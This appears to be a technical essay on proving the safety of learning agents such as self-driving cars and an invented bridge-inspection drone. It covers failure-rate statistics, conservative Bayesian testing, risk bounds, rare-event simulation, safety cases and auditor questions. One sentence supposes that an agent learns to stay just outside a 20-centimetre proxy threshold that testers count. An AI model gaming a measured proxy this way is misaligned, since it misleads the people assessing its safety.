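After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. This does not by itself make the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour unreasonable. At that rate, a given critical system still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

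*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

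Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a fleet that size is already a deployment, and the public bears the risk of the test.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) responded to Kalra and Paddock by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths, which takes about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone. Counting crashes is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it supports a claim about deaths only if the agent's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, which a million miles can't show. A drone developer who counts approaches within 20 centimetres of the bridge has the same problem, especially if the agent has learned to stay just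 outside that distance, at 21 centimetres.

Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available. They said they had therefore set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although other writers had credited them with one.

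### Counting what the developer already knows

Evidence from design reviews, proofs or earlier products can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bayesian statistics combines such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior chosen.

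Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε", where ε is an engineering goal well below the limit. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If the tests are clean, the worst prior puts the stated confidence θ exactly at ε and everything else just above Δ. Bayes' rule then gives, for 95% confidence in the limit,

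N ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (Δ − ε)

For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. With θ = 0.9, showing that a car matches the human death rate takes 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it takes 476 million. For the drone, with a goal of one failure in a million missions, the formula requires about 7,500 missions at θ = 0.9 and 52,000 at θ = 0.1. It requires none at θ = 0.95, because the assessor already had the required confidence.

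The argument then depends on justifying θ, and Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has a formula that helps. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would justify θ = 0.9. But a product counts as a success only if it met the goal of one in a million, and establishing that by testing takes 3 million missions per product.

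A strong prior also stops helping once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with 43 deaths on record and a claimed death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Supporting that claim takes 5 billion miles of driving under classical statistics and 79 billion under their method.

Retraining requires more testing, because the assessor knows only that the new version is probably no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, giving the assessor 90% confidence that it met the strict goal. If the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the developer is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

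An operator may care more about whether the next batch of missions will be free of failures than about the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that it will be. With θ = 0.9 and the drone's goal of one in a million, 30,000 failure-free test missions give a probability of at least 94% that the next 30,000 will also be failure-free, compared with at least 87% without any testing. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion, the same test record gives only 50%. The worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for a claim about the failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

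The log also needs to distinguish between kinds of failure. A safety monitor in a car can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a hazard, and some logs record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The developer should therefore log each outcome in terms of the failure event from the start.

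A regulator can also let the fleet grow in stages, each short enough to be supported by the record so far. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes one such method, called confidence bootstrapping, whose inventors consider the practice inevitable. The method limits exposure at each stage, but the first stage still depends almost entirely on the prior.

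### Bounding total-outcome CVaR

CVaR at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of missions, and only about αN of N test missions fall in that tail. At α = 0.0001, about three of 30,000 test missions do.

Even a large sample gives no upper bound on CVaR unless the damage from a single mission is limited. Suppose one mission in a million causes damage of a billion. Such missions add 10 million to CVaR at α = 0.0001, but a test of 30,000 missions has a 97% chance of including none of them.

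Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, assume a known cap L on the cost and give a bound for a broad class of coherent measures, which includes CVaR and EVaR. Let M be the highest cost seen in N runs. By the zero-failure rule, with "costs more than M" as the failure, at most a fraction η of all missions cost more than M, with 95% confidence, if

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − η)

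The worst possibility is then that a fraction η of missions cost L and all the others cost M. For CVaR, with η below α, this gives

CVaR ≤ M + (η/α)(L − M)

If η is α or more, the bound is just L, which was already known before the test. The developer therefore needs more than 3/α runs to get a tighter bound on CVaR.

Akella and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without coming within 15 centimetres of each other. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.02, they needed 149 runs, and the bound lay a fifth of the way from M to L. They repeated the procedure 50 times and compared each bound with the CVaR from 20,000 runs. All 50 bounds held, although two or three misses would not have been surprising at 95% confidence. They drew the starting positions evenly from the whole arena, so the bounds apply to that mix and not to robots that usually start in a crowded corner.

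The method needs far fewer than 30,000 runs because η is large. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, CVaR is the failure probability divided by α. When no run fails, the bound on CVaR is η/α, so the failure probability is at most η, or 2% after 149 runs, which is no better than the bound from counting failures.

Proving the target through CVaR can even take more missions than counting failures. Suppose a failed drone mission costs between 10,000 and 20,000, and the highest cost in the tests is 40. To prove the target by showing that CVaR at α = 0.0001 is below 10,000, the developer needs an η of about half of α, which takes 60,000 missions. Counting failures takes 30,000. The extra testing makes sense only if the regulator also limits the size of the loss.

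### Why mission records don't give the nested value

A nested value depends on how risk builds up during the mission, so it can't be estimated from final outcomes alone, however many are logged. At α = 0.1, the drone's sheltered route, with its three 1% events, has a nested value of 0.001. A route with a single one-in-a-million event has a nested value of 0.00001, even though both routes have a failure probability of one in a million.

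Recording every step helps only if the same states recur. Suppose the wind at the bridge never repeats exactly, so each mission passes through a state that no other mission visits. In one possible world, every such state has a failure probability of 0.00001. In another, one state in 100 has a failure probability of 0.001, the others are safe, and nothing observable distinguishes the dangerous ones. Records from the two worlds follow the same distribution, but at α = 0.1 the nested value is 0.0001 in the first world and 0.001 in the second. The overall failure probability is 0.00001 in both, so an auditor who needs only that number doesn't have to tell the worlds apart.

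To estimate the nested value, the developer must know the distribution of what comes next from each state. There are three ways to get it:

- a model that gives the probabilities;
- a simulator that can restart from the same state many times;
- an assumption that similar states carry similar risks, which lets the developer pool them.

Restarting the simulator from a rare state greatly reduces the simulation needed. On the sheltered route, only one mission in 10,000 reaches the state where a gust has caught the drone and its stabilizer has failed. Seeing about three brake failures from that state takes 300 visits to it, which would require 3 million complete missions. A simulator that starts there needs only 300 short runs.

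The work can still grow quickly. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, first released in 2025, study agents that apply the entropic risk measure at every step and can sample any action in any state. They ask how many samples it takes to learn the best achievable risk value to a given accuracy, or a policy close to it. The number grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, as it does for an agent that minimizes average cost, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. The difference lies in the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ. For average cost, the requirement grows as H³. For nested entropic risk with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, it grows at least as fast as

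exp(βH) / β²

where β is the degree of caution. They also give an algorithm whose requirement grows with exp(2βH), so the exponential growth is real and not just a weakness of the proof.

At β = 0.5, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the requirement for average cost by 8 and this lower bound by about 148. At a horizon of 100, the exponential factor alone is about 5 × 10²¹. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 at a horizon of 10 multiplies the bound by 37.

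The entropic measure weights each outcome by the exponential of β times its cost. With β = 0.1, an outcome that costs 100 more than the ordinary ones and has a probability of one in 22,000 contributes as much as all of them together, so the developer has to draw enough samples to see it. These sampling requirements are worst-case results for finding a good policy, and evaluating a fixed one may take fewer samples. They don't carry over directly to nested CVaR, which is difficult for a different reason, namely that only a fraction α of the samples at each state falls in the tail that sets the value.

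For an undiscounted entropic objective, testing on complete missions is enough in principle, because the nested risk value equals the risk value of the total cost. Rare, high-cost missions are still just as hard to sample.

### Making rare failures common

In a simulator, the developer can make trouble more likely and correct for this afterwards. This technique, importance sampling, weights each simulated failure by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

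On the sheltered route, suppose the developer raises the probability of each of the three 1% events to 50%. One run in eight then fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimate is 0.125 × 0.000008, which is the correct one in a million. About 700 runs give this estimate with a standard error of 10%, while ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs for the same precision.

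For a real agent, nobody knows in advance which events to make more likely. The cross-entropy method finds them over repeated rounds of simulation. After each round, it picks out the runs that came closest to failure and shifts the probabilities towards what happened in those runs. Another technique, splitting, copies a run whenever it gets closer to failure and continues each copy with fresh randomness, without changing the probabilities of events. It then multiplies the estimated probabilities of the successive stages to estimate the probability of failure.

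All these methods can overlook a kind of failure that the developer didn't steer the simulator towards. Suppose the drone can also lose its position signal and hit the bridge, with probability 0.0001, and the altered simulator leaves that probability unchanged. There is a 93% chance that none of the 700 runs includes such a failure. The developer would then report a failure probability of one in a million with a small error margin, when the true probability is about 100 times higher. An auditor should also ask for some ordinary simulation and for several altered simulators that make different failures more likely.

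### Searching for a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to ACAS X, looks for failures instead of measuring their frequency. It treats the tester as a second agent whose actions are the random disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise and a pilot's slow response. The tester receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each disturbance equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the most likely path to failure gets the highest score. The search learns from earlier attempts which disturbances bring the aircraft closer together.

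The search produces a concrete scenario that engineers can replay. Lee and colleagues also ran it on ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. This comparison is useful when a new system has to be at least as good as an old one.

The failure path that a stress test finds can be much less likely than failure overall. Suppose a drone makes 500 decisions per mission, each with a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of a collision. The search returns one of 500 equally likely ways to fail, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the drone fails in about 1 in 100,000 missions. An unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper bound on the failure probability, because it may have missed existing failures. A developer should use stress testing to find and repair weaknesses, then estimate the repaired policy's failure probability by other means.

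### Errors in the simulator

More simulation reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the simulator. If the sheltered route requires three events and the simulator makes each one three times too rare, the estimated probability of that route will be about 27 times too low, even after a billion runs.

If the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total at every step, the failure probability over T steps can be off by as much as Tδ. To keep that error within 0.00001, a tenth of the drone's limit, over a 500-step mission, δ must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. Showing that real flights depart from the simulator no more often than that would take about 150 million steps without a departure, or 300,000 missions, while testing the drone directly takes 30,000 missions.

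Simulation therefore saves testing only when the developer can check its parts separately. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring a probability to within 20% takes 96 occurrences, or about 9,600 trials for a 1% event. The developer could estimate the probability of a gust from weather records, and those of the stabilizer and brake failing from test rigs. If each estimate is at most 20% too low, their product is too low by a factor of at most 1.2³, or 1.7. Fewer than 30,000 trials of the separate parts would then support a claim of about one in a million, which would take 3 million complete missions to test directly. But the developer must test the stabilizer in strong gusts, and the brake in a gust with the stabilizer already broken, or the product will miss any common cause of the failures.

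In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passed now matter more. If the drone's simulator fails to register half of all rotor contacts, the true failure probability is twice the estimate. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the simulator, no number of clean runs can by itself justify 95% confidence in the drone.

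## Assembling the safety case

A safety case lists the conditions that test results depend on, such as a realistic simulator and an unchanged policy, as separate claims that an auditor can check.

### The claim and its parts

The top claim restates the regulator's target for a defined use. For a bridge-inspection drone, it might be: "On inspections of road bridges in winds of up to 10 metres per second, release 3.1 of the agent lets a rotor touch the structure on at most one mission in 10,000." It rests on five further claims:

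1. The failure event covers everything the regulator wants to limit, and the test software registers it whenever it happens.
2. Gusts, sensor faults and awkward bridges occur in the environment model about as often, and in the same combinations, as in the defined use.
3. The agent in service follows the same policy as the agent the developer tested, including its fallback rules and the time it has to plan.
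4. In the tests, the policy's failure probability is below Δ with a stated confidence.
5. In operation, missions rarely leave the defined use, and the operator will notice if any of the other claims stops being true.

More computation can strengthen only the fourth claim. The others need weather records, software inspection and an agreement with the regulator about what counts as a failure.

The agent's objective isn't part of any of these claims. It belongs under the third claim, as supporting evidence about the design. The statement "The agent minimizes nested CVaR" helps explain why the developer expected a cautious policy and why a retrained version might also pass. An auditor can check that the objective serves only as supporting evidence by deleting it from the safety case. If the remaining argument no longer supports the top claim, the developer was relying on the objective instead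 of the failure probability.

The target may also cover accidents unrelated to the agent's choices, such as those caused by a failed motor. In that case, the developer has to give the agent a share of Δ. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects aviation regulators to extend such shares from hardware to learned components. However, he finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to turn a share into a performance requirement.

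Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The safety analysis allots missed signs a probability of 0.0004 per flight, and Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign because an average flight passes two signs. An agent's developer has to make the same kind of correction if the allotted probability is per mission but the tests count single manoeuvres.

### Adjusting a test result for real operation

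*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) provides the arithmetic that connects the fourth claim to the fifth. (An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other properties.) The paper's framework sets a probability target for a learned component and a confidence level for showing that the component meets it.

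Their example is a component that detects stop signs in images from a car's camera. It fails if it misses a sign without marking its answer as doubtful. The target is a failure probability of 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images with stop signs, the component must fail on fewer than 149. This limit is below the 200 failures expected on average from a component exactly at the target because the required confidence is so high.

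That calculation assumes that the car stays within the conditions of the test, which in this case are German public roads. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions, so Kläs and colleagues count every such use as a failure. If p is the upper bound from testing and q is the share of uses outside the tested conditions, then

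Pr(failure) ≤ p(1 − q) + q

With q at 0.0005, p can be at most 0.0015. The estimate of q comes from fleet data and expert judgment. It rises over time as roads and signs change, so a safety case built this way needs an expiry date.

The developer can recover some of the loss by catching problems during operation. Let d be the share of failures within the tested conditions that the system catches and handles safely, and e the corresponding share of uses outside them. The bound becomes

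Pr(failure) ≤ p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − e)

Kläs and colleagues' expression gives a slightly lower value, but the difference is negligible here. In their example, a runtime check catches 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a d of only 0.30 at 99.99% confidence. A satellite-navigation check catches 99% of border crossings, which make up half of the uses outside the tested conditions, so e is 0.495. Wrong labels in the test data, by contrast, lower the permissible test result. If 0.1% of labels are wrong and each may hide a failure, the developer has to subtract 0.001.

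| What the calculation includes | Highest permissible p |
|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.002 |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 |
| The same, plus the runtime check for failures | 0.0021 |
| The same, plus the border check | 0.0025 |
| The same, plus wrong labels | 0.0015 |

Kläs and colleagues recommend learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but advise against counting their benefit in the calculation. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches would require a representative sample of them, which the developer lacks. A border check doesn't have this problem, because the developer can measure where the border is.

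The framework judges a component one image at a time, so when a safety target covers an agent's whole mission, q must be the share of missions that leave the tested conditions at any point. If one step in a million leaves those conditions, up to 0.0005 of 500-step missions are affected. Counting these missions as failures could put the failure rate at five times a limit of 0.0001.

The bounds on p and d can each be wrong, and Kläs and colleagues don't reduce the overall confidence to account for this. The combined confidence is still at least 99.98% when each bound has 99.99% confidence, but it may be as low as 90% when each has 95%.

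### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

The UN's global rules for driverless vehicles make the safety case a legal document. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, lists submission of "a valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

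According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case in countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a designated assessor may review it elsewhere. Sidley notes that regulators may also require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Countries in the approval system accept one another's decisions, so if one authority approves a weak safety case, the vehicles can end up on the roads of many countries.

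UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* adds explanations and examples about safety cases and the credibility of simulations. Because the rules leave the numerical target to the manufacturer, an auditor has to check the justification for Δ as well as the evidence that the vehicle meets it.

Guidance for learning agents in aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a set of data, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

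The most specific advice on such agents is in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York. It adapts an existing method for supervised learning into six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. It advises assuming that the reward function, the agent's training objective, reveals very little about the agent's overall behaviour. Under this method, a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they build the agent.

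They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, may collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. They also built a Markov model from another 5,000 trials.

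| Result | Developers' trials | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but performs poorly near obstacles, and they advise returning to an earlier stage. The hidden plan exposed this weakness, which the developers' own tests had missed. Whether the weakness violates the target depends on whether the target applies to the average mission or to every starting position.

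An auditor should still reject the rest of this evidence as it stands. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 58%. An average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones doesn't show how many missions exceeded 20. The first formal requirement, as printed, also swaps the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so it requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that this is a slip in the write-up, but a model checker would not have detected the same error in its input, so the auditor has to read the exact property that the tool checked.

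### An invented drone trained on nested CVaR

The drone in this example and all its figures are invented. Its target is one failure in 10,000 missions, so Δ is 0.0001. The developer trained the agent on nested CVaR at α = 0.1, with failure as the only cost and no discounting, then froze the policy and collected three results:

- The policy's nested value is 0.0005.
- The backward recursion on a table model of the drone gives a failure probability of 0.00003.
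- In 100,000 missions in a detailed flight simulator, a number the developer fixed in advance, the drone fails three times. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.000078.

The nested value is an upper bound on the failure probability, but it is five times the limit, so it doesn't prove that the drone meets the target. The simulation result does prove this if the simulator is right. The table model predicted three failures in 100,000 missions, which is close to the simulation result and suggests that the model's simplifications caused little error. But if the developer took the frequency of gusts for both from the same weather file, the match isn't evidence that the frequency is correct.

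The margin is thin enough that the corrected bound exceeds 0.0001 if the simulator underestimates the failure rate by 30%. The second claim, about the environment model, therefore needs its own evidence, such as wind measurements at real bridges and bench tests of the parts that can fail.

Missions outside the tested conditions use up the margin even faster. Under the formula of Kläs and colleagues, a p of 0.000078 allows a q of at most 0.000022, or about one mission in 45,000. If the wind rises above the tested range on one mission in 1,000, the drone must detect this and get home safely on at least 97.8% of those missions. About 135 trials in such winds without a failure would support this rate at 95% confidence.

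Combining that bound with the one from the simulator guarantees only 90% confidence overall. To keep 95%, the developer can require 97.5% from each. The bound on p then rises to 0.000088, the drone must handle 98.8% of the windy missions, and the developer needs about 300 trials.

Under the worst-case-model interpretation, the nested value supports a second claim, that the drone fails on at most 0.0005 of missions even if the probabilities of harmful events at each step are up to ten times higher than in the table model. This bound is weaker than the target but covers many more possible errors in the model, so a regulator may reasonably want both claims.

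The value also hints at how the drone fails. If every failure came from a single event, a factor of ten would raise 0.00003 to only about 0.0003. Some failures must therefore need two or more events in succession, and the auditor should ask which events these are, because errors in their probabilities multiply.

Suppose 0.0000278 of missions fail through one event and 0.0000022 through two. The developer can keep the policy fixed and repeat the nested recursion with smaller error factors. At a factor of 2.9, the result is 2.9 × 0.0000278 + 2.9² × 0.0000022, or about 0.000099. The developer can then claim that the drone meets the actual target as long as no step's probabilities are more than 2.9 times too low. This claim is more useful in a safety case than the original value at α = 0.1.

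The fifth claim still needs evidence after approval. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that operating conditions can shift in ways that nobody considered during design. Accident counts reveal such a shift slowly, because at 1,000 missions a month even a drone exactly at the limit has an accident only about every ten months. The operator can learn much sooner by monitoring the model's assumptions. If the model assumes strong gusts on 1% of missions, about ten missions a month should have them, and a month with 30 would show that the model is wrong.

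The 95% in this argument accounts only for sampling error. If the auditor also has a 10% doubt about the simulator and a 5% doubt about the estimate of q, the total doubt may reach 20%. With ten sub-claims and a 10% doubt about each, no guaranteed confidence would remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence in a completed case could easily fall to zero under a method like this. It agrees with the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are best for comparisons and what-if studies. In this case, comparing the doubts shows that checking the simulator is more useful than running another 100,000 simulated missions.

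### The same case with a mission-wide chance constraint

Suppose a second drone minimizes flight time under a mission-wide chance constraint of 0.0001. The developer used the multiplier method, which returned a policy with a computed risk of 0.00009. This figure is already an upper bound on the failure probability in the table model, so the developer doesn't need a separate recursion to translate the objective into the regulator's terms. The auditor should still repeat the calculation on the frozen policy.

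The claims about the failure event, the environment model, the policy's identity, and operation need as much work as before. Neither drone's objective limits the conditional failure probability in a rare bad state, so both developers have to check that probability too. The second developer still has to run the nested recursion on the finished policy to get a result about errors in the model.

Testing becomes harder. A test of 100,000 missions shows with 95% confidence that a drone meets the target only if the drone fails at most four times. The first drone, with a true failure probability of 0.00003, would pass this test 82% of the time. If the second drone's true failure probability is 0.00009, it would pass less than 6% of the time, and would need a test of about 2.7 million missions to have an even chance of passing.

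An agent that uses its whole risk limit to save time leaves no margin for sampling error or for missions outside the tested conditions. The developer should therefore train it to a stricter internal limit, such as 0.00003, and accept somewhat longer flights.

### The auditor's questions

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) bases its review of learning agents on questions, because developers given a list of claims may look only for evidence that supports them. The answers can reveal gaps that an auditor needs to know about before approving an agent. When asked whether the agent could detect unfamiliar situations, one engineer who worked on drone routes had no complete answer and assumed that some kind of anomaly detection would already be on board.

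An auditor should ask the questions below in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later evidence irrelevant.

| Question | Signs that the answer is inadequate |
|---|---|
| 1. What event does the target limit, over what period and in what conditions? | The developer quotes a risk level without a horizon, or leaves out missions in which a pilot took over. |
| 2. Which figure shows that the agent meets the target? | The figure is a nested value above Δ, a discounted cost or a statement that the objective is time-consistent. |
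| 3. Exactly which policy does the evidence cover? | The policy changed after testing, for example through retraining, a new decision rate or an added safety override. |
| 4. How did the developer compute its failure probability? | The figure comes from the training run or from a planner's optimistic estimates, or the formal property doesn't match the failure event. |
| 5. Where do the model's probabilities come from? | The model and the simulator share their inputs, but the developer presents their agreement as independent confirmation. Nobody has tested the supposedly independent faults together. |
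| 6. How many test missions were there, and how many failed? | There is a failure rate but no confidence bound, or the developer extended the test after a failure. |
| 7. Who chose the test conditions? | The developers saw every test in advance, or all the missions had random starts and none began in a difficult situation. |
| 8. How often will missions leave the tested conditions, and what happens then? | The answer is "never", or it relies on an anomaly detector whose catch rate nobody can measure. |
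| 9. What is the highest failure probability in any situation the mission can reach? | The developer knows only the average over all missions. |
| 10. If the agent replans, what limit does each new plan get? | Every plan gets the full mission limit again. |
| 11. What would make the developer withdraw the claim? | Only an accident would, or the safety case has no expiry date. |
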